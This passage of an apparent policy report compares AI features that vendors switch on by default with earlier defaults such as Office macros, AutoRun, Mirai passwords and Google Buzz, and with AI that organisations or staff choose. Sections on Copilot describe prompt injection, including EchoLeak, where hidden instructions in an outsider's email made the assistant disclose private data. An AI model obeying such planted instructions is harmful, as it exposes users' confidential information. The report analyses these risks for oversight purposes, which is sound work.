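| Stand-alone chatbots on personal accounts | Chosen | Chosen | Often no decision |

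Pushed AI reaches more consumers than chosen AI does, because everyone who uses a search engine sees automatic answers, while chatbots reach only the people who seek them out. If all 150 million users of Microsoft's Copilots were among the 900 million users of its AI features, the other 750 million used only other features, many of which people encounter without looking for them. People probably spend more time asking chatbots for things than asking pushed AI features, but no published data cover both kinds of use well enough to prove it.

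In early 2026, 41 percent of American employees said their organisation had integrated AI. If integration raised use among them by 36 percentage points, as encouragement did in Denmark, it would account for the AI use of roughly 15 percent of all employees, or three in ten of those who used AI at work. The Danish occupations were unusually well suited to chatbots, and introducing AI is not the same as encouraging people to use it, so the true share of users could easily be a fifth or a half. Even if it were a half, as many employees would be using AI by their own choice as because of their employer.

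How much of their AI organisations chose depends on whether we count spending or access. Firms that pay separately for ChatGPT Enterprise or Copilot have usually decided to adopt it, even if fear of their rivals influenced them. But there are about 15 times as many Microsoft 365 seats as paid Copilot seats, and eligible customers without Copilot get the free chat whether or not anyone in charge wanted it. Most organisations with a modern office suite therefore probably have some AI that they never decided to adopt, and most of it gets light use. Much of the heavier use that organisations didn't decide on comes from employees who chose a chatbot themselves.

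## What happened with earlier features that were switched on by default

Most pushed AI features are too new for anyone to know how they will turn out. But software and device makers have switched on other features by default for decades, and some caused enough trouble that a company, regulator or government eventually intervened.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often defaults go wrong, because people remember the failures and overlook defaults that nobody sued over, such as autosave and the spelling checker. The failures show how a default can cause harm, how long a correction can take and what damage remains afterwards. The table compares five defaults and one government subsidy.

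| Feature | Who turned it on | Who bore the harm | Time until the default changed | What forced the change | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | Microsoft, though users had to click past a warning in later versions | People who opened infected files, and their employers | About 27 years from the first widespread macro virus | Persistent attacks | Theft and loss of data |
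| Windows AutoRun | Microsoft | Owners of infected computers | More than ten years from the first attacks | A surge in malware | Damage from earlier infections |
| Default passwords | Device makers | Mostly websites and their users | Over seven years from the Mirai attacks to the UK ban | Legislation | The sale of millions of weak devices |
| Google Buzz | Google | Gmail users and people they emailed | Days | Users' complaints | Disclosure of private contacts |
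| Facebook face tagging | Facebook | Users whose faces it scanned without permission | Nine years, and two more until the shutdown | Lawsuits, regulators and public concern | Past identifications |
| Hospital record systems | Hospitals, with government money | Staff and patients, where systems worked badly | No reversal | – | Dependence on a few vendors |

### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. An accountant might write one to fill in the same report every month. Microsoft built macros into Word and Excel for customers who wanted to automate work like this, but all their other users got the feature too, including people who did not know a document could contain a program. In 1995, a macro virus called Concept began to spread through Word documents. In 1999, another called Melissa emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book.

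For years, Microsoft Office blocked a document's macros by default and showed a warning bar across the top of the page. But "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button", Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer wrote in an announcement quoted by Thurrott, a technology news site. Criminals wrote documents that told people to click the button, so the default protected only people who understood the warning.

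In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would start blocking macros in files from the internet without offering a button to enable them. The security company Sophos responded "at last". Microsoft then withdrew the change after customer feedback and resumed it on 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. Users can still run such a macro, but they must first unblock the file in its properties.

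The brief retreat suggests one reason the old setting lasted so long. Many businesses relied on macros in files they sent each other, so a safer default disrupted their work even if they had never been attacked. The block also did not end attacks by email, since criminals partly switched to other attachments, such as disk images.

### Windows AutoRun

AutoRun started a program as soon as someone put a disc into a computer, which made it easy to install software from a CD. It also worked with USB sticks, so malware could copy itself onto a stick and infect the next computer that someone plugged the stick into. By 2011, malware had been spreading this way for more than a decade, according to The Register (2011).

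In April 2009, after AutoRun had helped the Conficker worm spread, Microsoft (2009) announced that its next version of Windows would no longer run programs from USB sticks automatically. That August, it released the same change for older versions, but users had to find and install it themselves. In February 2011, Microsoft began offering the change through its regular updates, first as an optional update and later as an automatic one, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011).

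Infections then fell sharply. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that the number of infections per scanned computer in May 2011 was 59 percent lower than the 2010 rate on Windows XP and 74 percent lower on Windows Vista. Computerworld's headline figure of 82 percent is the largest fall since the start of 2011. The Register reports that the two systems had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

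These figures come from Microsoft and have no control group, so better antivirus software or a change in criminals' tactics could explain part of the fall. But the timing is good evidence that the default mattered. The fix had been available for 18 months to anyone who looked for it, and the large drop came only after Microsoft delivered it to everyone. Microsoft also limited the disruption by leaving AutoRun on for CDs and DVDs, which malware could not easily copy itself onto. IT Business Edge reports that AutoRun malware later increased again, even though newer versions of Windows would not launch it.

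### Default passwords and the Mirai botnet

Makers of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers often gave every unit of a model the same username and password. This made the devices easy to set up, and many owners never changed the password. In 2016, criminals used malware called Mirai to turn hundreds of thousands of these devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) traced how Mirai spread. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses and, when another device answered, tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a camera used one of the 62 pairs, and each was equally likely to be tried, one visit had a 16 percent chance of getting in, and ten visits had an 83 percent chance. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

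The attackers used these devices to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016, they hit the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the size of an average attack on the site. A month later they attacked Dyn, a company that directs browsers to the right servers, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

The owners of the devices suffered much less than the targets did. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 percent of the infections, while about half of the victims that Antonakakis and colleagues could locate were in the United States. Owners in Brazil might never notice that their cameras were attacking an American website, so they had little reason to change the passwords, and the cameras' makers had few angry customers. Makers that wanted to warn owners usually had no way to reach them. Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't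 change the password, so another infected device could soon reinfect it.

Governments had more reason to act. The UK began with a voluntary code for manufacturers, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, and passed a law in December 2022 that took effect on 29 April 2024. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, cites Mirai as an example of the attacks that such security rules address. According to the UK government's *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime*, each product must now have its own password or let the user set one. Preset passwords may not count upwards from one unit to the next or be easy to guess. Manufacturers must also tell buyers how long they will supply security updates.

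The UK government's *Regulations* lists exemptions from the law for medical devices, smart meters, vehicle charge points and most laptops, among others. A larger limitation is that the law does not cover cameras already on people's walls or those that companies sell only in other countries. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* found in 2026 that attackers were still using much the same method on the same kinds of device.

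### Google Buzz

On 9 February 2010, Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail. Users saw a message with two choices, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Google enrolled some people who clicked "Nah" in parts of Buzz anyway, and did not adequately tell those who clicked "Sweet!" that Buzz would publish the names of the people they emailed most. The "Turn Off Buzz" link did not remove users completely.

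Thousands of people complained. For some of them, the list of frequent contacts included patients, ex-spouses, employers or competitors. Google changed the feature within days and closed Buzz the following year. It probably moved so quickly because the people at risk were its own users, who could see the problem and knew whom to blame. But even a few days was too long for some users, because someone who had learned from Buzz that their former spouse was writing to a lawyer would still know it after Google changed the setting.

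In 2011, Google settled with the FTC without admitting that it had broken the law. It agreed to independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. It also had to get users' express consent before sharing their information with others in new ways that contradicted what it had told them when collecting it.

FTC Commissioner Thomas Rosch voted for the settlement but expressed serious doubts about this consent rule in a statement attached to the agency's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011). He noted that Google had promised to ask for consent but had never promised that users would have to opt in. The rule would also cover even trivial new sharing in every Google product for two decades. He wondered whether Google had accepted such a burden because it hoped the FTC would later impose the same rule on its competitors.

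The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had filed a complaint about Google before the case began. According to EPIC's *In re Google Buzz*, the group went back to the FTC after the settlement and asked it to examine a report that Google tracked the location of people who had opted out.

### Facebook's face tagging

In 2010, Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions. The software analysed a user's profile picture and the photos in which friends had tagged them to produce a template, a set of measurements for recognising their face. When a friend uploaded a new photo, Facebook suggested the user's name. According to the FTC's (2019) complaint against the company, the feature was on by default, and users could opt out by changing a setting from "Friends" to "No One".

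In December 2017, Facebook began replacing this setting with a new one called Face Recognition, which also allowed new uses, such as warning people that someone might be impersonating them. It showed existing users a notice up to three times and, if they did nothing, gave them the new setting with their old choice carried over. About 60 million accounts never got the new setting, roughly half because their owners had not received the notice three times and half because the accounts were new. In April 2018, Facebook wrote in a revised data policy that it used face recognition "if you have it turned on". For these accounts, however, it was on unless their owners had turned it off, and the FTC alleged that the policy misled them.

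In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle an FTC case that mostly concerned other matters, such as app developers' access to people's data, so the amount is a poor measure of what this default cost the company. The settlement also required Facebook to get opt-in consent before using face templates in ways that went beyond what it had told users, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*. That September, Facebook said it would drop the old tagging setting, The Washington Times (2019) reports. People who still had it would get face recognition only if they turned it on.

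Illinois users had meanwhile been suing since 2015 under a state law that requires companies to get permission before collecting data such as faces and fingerprints. In 2021, a judge approved a $650 million settlement. Nearly 1.6 million people had submitted claims, and each would get at least $345, according to Claims Journal (2021). People affected by a default rarely receive any money for it, but these users did because the state law let ordinary consumers sue.

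In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion templates. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) attributed the decision to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules, and did not mention the lawsuit. He wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had "opted in". Since Facebook had carried over people's old settings, some of these users may only have left on a feature that Facebook had switched on years before.

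Some blind users lost a feature they valued. Facebook's software describes photos aloud to them, and it had been able to name people in about 4 percent of those photos. After the shutdown, it could still say how many people were in a photo but no longer used face recognition to identify them.

Deleting the templates was a far more complete reversal than most defaults get, but Meta still developed face recognition again. In June 2026, WIRED found an inactive face recognition system for Meta's smart glasses in an app on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed nearly all of it the next day and described it as "purely exploratory", according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

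### Hospital records and the 2009 subsidies

Governments can also push technology. In 2009, the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt electronic health records. Unlike a feature switched on by default, these records required each hospital to choose a system, sign a contract and train its staff. The case therefore tests whether an organisation that makes a formal decision under pressure also ends up with good oversight.

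The money pushed hospitals to adopt electronic records. According to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, from ONC, the federal office for health technology, 9 percent of hospitals had them in 2008 and 96 percent in 2021. The two figures are not strictly comparable because ONC changed what it counted in 2014, as *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* explains. *Pre-pandemic assessment* looked at individual functions, such as recording doctors' notes, and found that the average share of hospitals with each one rose from 36 percent in 2009 to 91 percent in 2019.

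Some of this adoption would have happened without the subsidies. Fierce Healthcare describes a study in which Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the subsidies with hospitals that were not. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the law and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among the others, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 points a year afterwards. If adoption at the eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as it did at the others, the subsidies added about 8 points a year. That is a strong assumption, since the eligible hospitals were adopting faster even before the law.

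Oversight was much stronger before installation than after. Vendors needed certification for their products to qualify for the programme, and approved bodies reviewed each product before hospitals installed it. The programme also called for tests of how products performed in real use, but these "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

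*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) used 8,657 yearly results from a test of whether hospitals' systems catch unsafe drug orders. The average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018, but systems still failed about a third of the test. Scores varied widely between hospitals as well as between vendors, so a hospital could choose its system carefully and still not know how safe it was in use. The study doesn't compare these systems with paper, which gives no warnings, so it isn't evidence that the subsidies made care more dangerous.

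To receive the subsidies, hospitals also had to record particular data about patients and report on the quality of care. Doctors have complained for years about the time they spend typing, though it is hard to tell how much of that typing is due to the subsidies and how much to billing rules or poor design. Adler-Milstein conceded to Medical Xpress (2017) that the programme might not feel like money well spent "given the many challenges with EHRs", but she expected that it would a decade later.

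Hospitals usually replace their record systems to get better ones. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* reviewed 40 publications about such moves. In 23 publications, the new system could do more than the old one. Only four involved a move from an already advanced system to one that was clearly about as capable. The most common move was from a system the hospital had built itself to one from Epic, the largest vendor. Some moves took as long as seven years.

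According to *A problem of Epic proportion*, the subsidy deadlines favoured vendors that could already install systems quickly, but hospital mergers and Epic's good record with complicated projects also concentrated the market. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic gains more ground in hospital EHR market share* reports that Epic supplied 42.3 percent of American acute care hospitals by 2024. Vendors may also have been reluctant to help hospitals exchange records because this would make it easier for customers to leave. *The relationship between hospital and ehr vendor market dynamics* gives this as a reason to expect less data exchange where vendors compete, but it is a hypothesis, not direct evidence of vendors' motives.

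### Defaults that made people safer

The fix for AutoRun was also a supply-pushed change. Microsoft altered people's computers without most of them asking, and they were better off for it. Automatic security updates work the same way. Once a software maker publishes a fix, criminals can study it to find the flaw, so people who delay installing it are in more danger than before.

Deutsche Telekom, a German telecoms company, had a similar experience in November 2016. A version of Mirai attacked its customers' routers through the system the company used to manage them remotely, causing an outage. The company could also update the routers automatically, so it repaired them quickly and customers had to do very little. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that a channel for updates can save people from an attack, but also gives attackers a way in if its maker does not secure it.

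Updates can also go wrong without any attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. People had to repair many of them by hand. Suppliers can reduce this risk without making people install every update themselves, by sending each update to a few machines first and building in a way to return to the old version.

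Encryption is another good candidate for a default. In April 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users, so that even the company could not read their messages. Few of them would have turned it on themselves, and each conversation would have been private only if everyone in it had done so. Police forces object that encryption also protects criminals. The owner of an encrypted computer can also lose their files for good if they lose both the password and the recovery key.

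### Chosen technologies that escaped review

People also bring unchecked technology into work because they like it. After the iPhone appeared in 2007, employees began reading work email on their own phones and storing work files on services such as Dropbox. They sought out these products, often because the ones their employer supplied were worse.

IBM started letting employees use their own phones for work in 2010. Two years later, its chief information officer, Jeanette Horan, said the company had found that many employees had little idea which apps were risky. Some were automatically forwarding work email to personal accounts. IBM banned Dropbox on employees' phones and turned off Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because IBM did not know where Apple might store what people said.

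In one respect, these technologies were harder to oversee than a pushed feature. A company can learn about a new feature from its software vendor's announcements, but it may have no record of an employee's personal Dropbox account and may be unable to retrieve the files when the employee leaves. IBM had a department that looked into the problem, but a small firm might learn of it only after a leak.

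### What separates the good defaults from the bad

Several of the harmful defaults let outsiders act on a person's computer or learn something about them. Macros and AutoRun ran other people's programs, a shared password let strangers in, and Buzz published people's contacts. Blocking macros and encrypting messages restrict what outsiders can do or see, so these defaults protect even people who never think about them. Automatic updates are an exception, because they let the software maker change the computer. They are still usually a good default, since nearly everyone wants security flaws fixed and the maker normally does too.

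Gmail users had no such agreement about Buzz. Some may have been happy to show friends whom they emailed, but for a doctor or a person with a violent former partner, this could be dangerous. The more people differ in what they want, the more of them any single default will serve badly, and the people Buzz's default served worst also had the most to lose.

How quickly a supplier corrects a bad default seems to depend on who is hurt and who would object to the correction. Google's own users complained about Buzz, few of them depended on it, and Google changed it within days. Mirai mostly hurt people who had never bought the cameras, and it took legislation to change the passwords. Macro viruses hurt Microsoft's customers, but other customers needed macros, and the problem lasted for decades. This explanation is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish a rule.

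A supplier can withdraw most faulty updates, but once a default has revealed information, nobody can make it private again. Such defaults need more care before launch, because complaints will come too late to help the first people affected. An AI note-taker that emails a transcript to everyone invited to a meeting carries the same risk as Buzz, while a drafting button that does nothing until someone presses it does not.

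Some AI assistants have a weakness much like that of macros. If an assistant reads incoming email, a stranger can hide instructions in a message and the assistant may follow them. A warning that users can dismiss with one click is unlikely to work better here than it did in Word.

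## How pushed AI features affect review and monitoring

Most sizeable organisations have a procedure for approving new software, which starts when somebody asks to buy or install a product. An AI feature that arrives in an update can bypass this procedure without anyone breaking a rule, because nobody makes such a request.

### What organisations do before they let software in

In a typical procedure, someone explains what the software is for, and specialists check its security and how it handles personal data. The organisation then agrees a contract, trains staff, names a person to look after the system and makes sure that logs record what it does. Larger organisations put more effort into the procedure when the risk is higher. A city spokesperson says in OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026) that Portland, Oregon, reviews every new AI tool it considers, and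 that the review gets stricter as the risk rises.

England's National Health Service has a procedure for giving staff the paid version of Microsoft's Copilot. According to *Onboarding to M365 Copilot*, a health organisation joins a shared policy for labelling sensitive documents, buys licences and has a local administrator file a request. The administrator then assigns the licences to individual staff. A general-purpose assistant can also change the risks of work that an organisation approved years earlier. *Guidance for IG professionals*, which NHS England wrote for information governance staff, says organisations may have to revise the privacy assessments of older projects, such as a research study, if people will now use Copilot in them.

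The table shows what tends to happen to each step when AI arrives inside a product that the organisation has already approved.

| Step | New product | AI added by an update |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Someone says what the product is for | Usually skipped |
| Security and privacy review | Specialists examine the product | The old review covers the suite, but perhaps not the new feature |
| Contract | The organisation negotiates or at least reads it | Existing terms usually carry over |
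| Training | Often before staff get access | Often after, if at all |
| Named owner | The organisation appoints someone | The suite's administrator, by default |
| Logging | The organisation sets it up and tests it | Existing logs may or may not record what the AI does |

Several of these steps still happen in part. The statement of need is the one most likely to disappear altogether, and if nobody has said what an AI assistant is for, the firm doesn't know which of its results to check. A firm that buys an assistant specifically to draft client letters, for example, can check after three months whether the letters are any good.

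Vendors often warn administrators before turning on a feature. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, would turn on AI features that its business customers had not configured by 22 October 2026. Administrators could still refuse, but only if they acted on the notice in time.

The same thing can happen to AI that an organisation chose with care. Microsoft plans to turn on Anthropic's Claude models inside Copilot for customers in the EU and some neighbouring countries on 9 December 2026, unless they opt out or limit access first, according to Runbook Lab's *MC1546438*. A company that spent months reviewing Copilot would still get another developer's models by default. Its review would cover only the product as it was before the change, so updates like this one weaken the distinction between chosen and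 pushed AI.

Organisations do seem to review AI more carefully when they have to pay for it. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because they feared it would expose confidential data. CoreView sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from such fears, so the share may be too high. These organisations had a deployment decision they could delay, whereas those that received the free Copilot Chat with their existing plan first had to notice that they had it.

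### How an assistant turns up old files

An assistant inside an office suite normally has the same permissions as the person using it, so it can search any file that person could open. This would be safe if everyone's permissions were right.

Suppose that in 2019 someone in an accounting firm's personnel department shared a salary spreadsheet through a link that all staff could open. Nobody else opened it because they didn't know where it was. Seven years later, a trainee asks the firm's new AI assistant what people in her job earn, and it finds the spreadsheet. The permission was always too broad, but it did no harm while the file was hard to find.

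In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, an anonymous senior NHS patient safety manager describes getting an email that said Copilot had launched and was free for all staff. After logging in, the manager saw personnel folders, meeting notes and files with sensitive patient information, and feared having just put them on the internet. The manager closed the program and wrote to the information governance team, which replied that no patient or staff data should ever go into Copilot and that staff who put it there would be responsible.

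Clive Flashman, the charity's chief digital officer, reassured the manager that no information was leaving Microsoft's cloud and that Copilot should not have changed who could see what. But he thought the team's reply was little help, because a patient safety manager's ordinary work is incident investigations, complaints and papers for inquests, nearly all of which contain patient or staff data. Taken literally, the rule banned the manager from using Copilot for most of the job.

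This is one person's account, though Flashman asked staff at other NHS organisations and thought every rollout they described was poor. Review had taken place, including an NHS England trial with 30,000 users and a written privacy assessment. But the reviewers were far removed from the people who opened the email, and local organisations had to explain the rollout, with mixed results.

An organisation can reduce the risk by correcting permissions, labelling sensitive files so that the assistant skips them, or blocking the assistant from whole sites. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* tells the public that health organisations will move information that Copilot should not access. In October 2026, Microsoft extended one of its label settings to block every feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that analyses a file's contents, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block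 All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). The change applies to labels that organisations had already set up. It does not protect unlabelled files, which probably include many of the oldest.

A firm that buys an assistant can clean up its file permissions before handing out licences. If the assistant arrives in an update, staff may be searching with it before the cleanup is finished. The difference is smaller for Copilot than for some products, since its free version has only limited access to work files. Bad permissions are worth finding anyway, because a criminal who steals an employee's password can search the same files.

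### Two faults in Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. Hidden instructions in an outsider's email could make Copilot disclose private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Fixing it took about five months, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, and customers did not have to install anything.

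*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak as a case study and concludes from public information that Copilot's defences caught neither the malicious message going in nor the private data coming out. To find out why, or to judge whether the fix is adequate, investigators would need detailed logs and a record of how Microsoft had changed the defences. Microsoft has not made these public, so a customer that wanted to review Copilot again after the incident would have had to rely mostly on Microsoft's own account.

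The second fault involved a safeguard that customers had set up. Organisations can label emails as confidential and tell Copilot not to process anything with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. Thirteen days later, on 3 February, Microsoft issued an advisory attributing the fault to an error in its code that affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

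Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they were not already allowed to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That limits the harm, since the users had written the emails themselves, but doesn't remove it. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI would process their correspondence, and that promise could have been broken for some weeks without the firm knowing.

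These customers had taken the precautions expected of a careful organisation, but the safeguard failed because of a mistake they could not see. Office365ITPros notes that confidential emails obviously end up in the Sent Items folder, so Microsoft could easily have tested for this. Customers could have caught it too, but only by retesting after each update, which few organisations do with software they already trust. Monitoring during use did work, as customers noticed the problem and reported it.

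Neither fault is good evidence that pushing AI makes it less safe, because both seem to have mainly affected the paid version of Copilot, which employers had generally decided to buy. In June 2026, researchers disclosed another flaw that could have let attackers steal emails and files if a user clicked a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) places it in Copilot Enterprise Search. An assistant that reads an organisation's email carries these risks whether the organisation chose it or the supplier pushed it. Microsoft's control over Copilot also let it repair EchoLeak for everyone at once, as supplier control did with Deutsche Telekom's routers.

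### Public bodies that switched AI off until they could review it

In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off AI features built into the devices it gives to members and staff. Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes an email from the Parliament's technical support desk, which explained that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself. The desk was still working out how much data reached the companies involved, and thought it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew.

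The European Parliament switched off AI writing assistants, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants on tablets and smartphones, but not ordinary email or calendar apps, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* also includes laptops. The Parliament declined to say which systems it had switched off.

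The Parliament was doing the security and privacy review that should have come before the features arrived, but it kept them switched off during the review. Few organisations have a technical department that would notice data leaving a phone and could act on it.

Turning off built-in AI did not stop people using AI. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July about 2,100 people at the Parliament, roughly a fifth of its staff, used it every day. Members and their assistants were drafting amendments with public chatbots, and some drafts cited laws that did not exist. The Parliament responded by building its own platform, with models from four companies. There is no evidence that the switch-off drove people to public chatbots, which many had probably used already, but it could not prevent their use. In its February email, the Parliament could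 only urge members to take similar care with their own phones.

Portland has considered going further, with a proposal from the council's president, Jamie Dunphy, to stop the city buying or introducing new AI until the end of 2027, or until a new data and privacy office is running and the council has passed rules on AI. *Portland Police Use of Microsoft Copilot Under Review* (McNamara, 2026) reports that one reason given in the proposal is that AI is "increasingly embedded in products offered to government". The council took up the proposal on 2 December 2026 (Windowbox, *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026*, 2026).

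Rules like this have to define new AI, and pushed features make that difficult. Portland's proposal exempts AI used for cybersecurity, as well as basic functions that the city can't separate from software it already has, such as spam filtering and spell check. The second exemption is sensible, since the city could otherwise go a year without a spam filter. But vendors decide which features customers can separate, and if a vendor builds an assistant into its word processor so that nobody can remove it, the city will have to argue about whether the assistant is "basic".

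Dunphy also doubted that all of the city's departments were following its existing review rules. OPB reports that the newspaper Street Roots had found Portland's police were planning to use Copilot, which the city had expressly barred them from using. The police wanted Copilot, so this was a failure to oversee AI that a department chose rather than AI that was pushed on it.

### AI that employees bring in themselves

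Any comparison with chosen AI has to include tools that the employee chose but the firm did not, which people in information security call shadow AI. An employee who pastes a client's financial records into a chatbot on a personal account bypasses all six steps, including the ones that a pushed feature would have kept.

Such use is common, but nobody knows how common. The MIT study and the Gallup surveys described earlier give only partial answers. ITPro repeats a claim by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers use AI covertly, but doesn't explain where the number comes from, and Netskope sells software for detecting such use. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, reports a much larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI, 57 percent said they had hidden it or presented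 its work as their own. Some of them may have been hiding their use of approved tools, so the figure doesn't measure unapproved use, but it suggests that employers who rely on staff to report their AI use will miss a lot of it.

| | Assistant built into approved software | Chatbot an employee brought in |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Administrators can see who has it | The employer may not know about it |
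| Logging | Central | In the employee's own account |
| Contract | Between the employer and the vendor | Consumer terms that the employee accepted |
| Off switch | Often one setting for everyone | A blocked website, which a personal phone gets around |
| Data within reach | Potentially everything the employee can open | What the employee pastes or uploads |
| People exposed | Potentially everyone with the software | People who looked for it |

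The built-in assistant does better on the first four rows, though not perfectly. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a flaw, revealed in August 2025, that could let people use Copilot to access files without leaving the usual trace in the audit log. Off switches can also improve after a feature has spread. *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* (Asböck, September 2026) describes a setting that now lets administrators disable Copilot Chat for all users. But an employer has no log of a personal chatbot account and no setting to close it.

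Some employers therefore use the built-in assistant to steer staff away from other AI tools. University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* asks staff who feel they need AI to use Copilot instead of alternatives because of its security measures, and forbids them to enter patient or confidential information even in Copilot. A product that reached the NHS through its existing supplier serves as the more controlled option in this case.

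Whether this reduces the total risk depends on how many people switch and how many start using AI who otherwise would not have. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees use personal chatbots, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of exposing something confidential. The firm can expect two exposures a year. Its software vendor then gives everyone an assistant with a 0.5 percent annual chance of exposure per user, and 300 people use it.

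If 60 of the 100 give up their chatbots for the assistant, the firm can expect 0.8 exposures a year from the remaining 40 and 1.5 from the assistant's 300 users. The total of 2.3 is slightly higher than before the firm introduced the assistant, even though the assistant is safer than the chatbots. If all 100 switch, the total falls to 1.5. Providing a safer tool gets only some people to stop using the old ones, so a firm that wants the lower total also has to get the rest to stop.

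The averages also don't show that a single fault can affect all users of a product at once. An employee who pastes the wrong file into a chatbot exposes that file, whereas a coding error in a built-in assistant can disable a safeguard in thousands of organisations at once, as it did in January 2026. In the NHS rollout that Microsoft (2026) announced, 505,000 staff will share one vendor and one set of safeguards. A fault that affected one user in a thousand would affect about 500 of them. Popular chatbots carry some of this risk too, because many people use the same few, but they can expose only what people have given them.

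### Whether people check AI they did not choose

Even a well-reviewed system needs someone to notice when its answers are wrong. Employers usually give this job to the user. For example, Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *M365 Copilot Pilot Acceptable Use Policy* requires staff to review everything Copilot produces, and calls each of them the "human-in-the-loop". A policy like this doesn't show whether staff actually do the reviews.

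Researchers have studied for decades how choice affects people's use of computer systems. *Explaining the Role of User Participation in Information System Use* (Jon Hartwick and Henri Barki, 1994) found that other people's expectations influenced how much employees intended to use a system when use was compulsory, but not when it was voluntary. Even people who regarded a system as compulsory differed in how far they meant to comply. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues, 2003) followed employees at four organisations that were introducing new technology, two of which made it compulsory. Social pressure again mattered only where use was compulsory, and its effect faded as people gained experience.

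These studies explain whether people use a system, not whether they check its output. They also don't fit pushed AI well. An employee who finds a new AI button in their email program did not choose to have it, but is not required to use it. Use was closer to compulsory at the Chinese medical-device company that set a quota for AI queries, and the quota led employees to submit many queries that nobody needed answered. We don't know how carefully they read the answers they did need.

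No published study appears to have compared how often people check AI they chose with how often they check AI they didn't ask for. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people about 936 tasks they had done with AI at work. People reported thinking less critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI. If people seek out tools they already trust, those who chose an AI tool may check it less than those who didn't.

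On the other hand, someone who has picked an assistant from three candidates has probably seen it make mistakes and knows where to look for them. Someone who finds it in software their employer approved may assume that a specialist has already checked it. The pension studies suggest that default settings can work as recommendations in this way. Lee and colleagues' survey also relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, which is easy to overrate. All of them used AI regularly, so the survey left out the reluctant users who matter most here.

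In a fair experiment, researchers would first ask employees whether they wanted an AI assistant, then give one to a random half of those who said yes and a random half of those who said no. They could plant harmless errors in the assistant's output and count how many each group caught.

Failing to check AI output is a problem whether or not the feature was pushed on users. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66 percent of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

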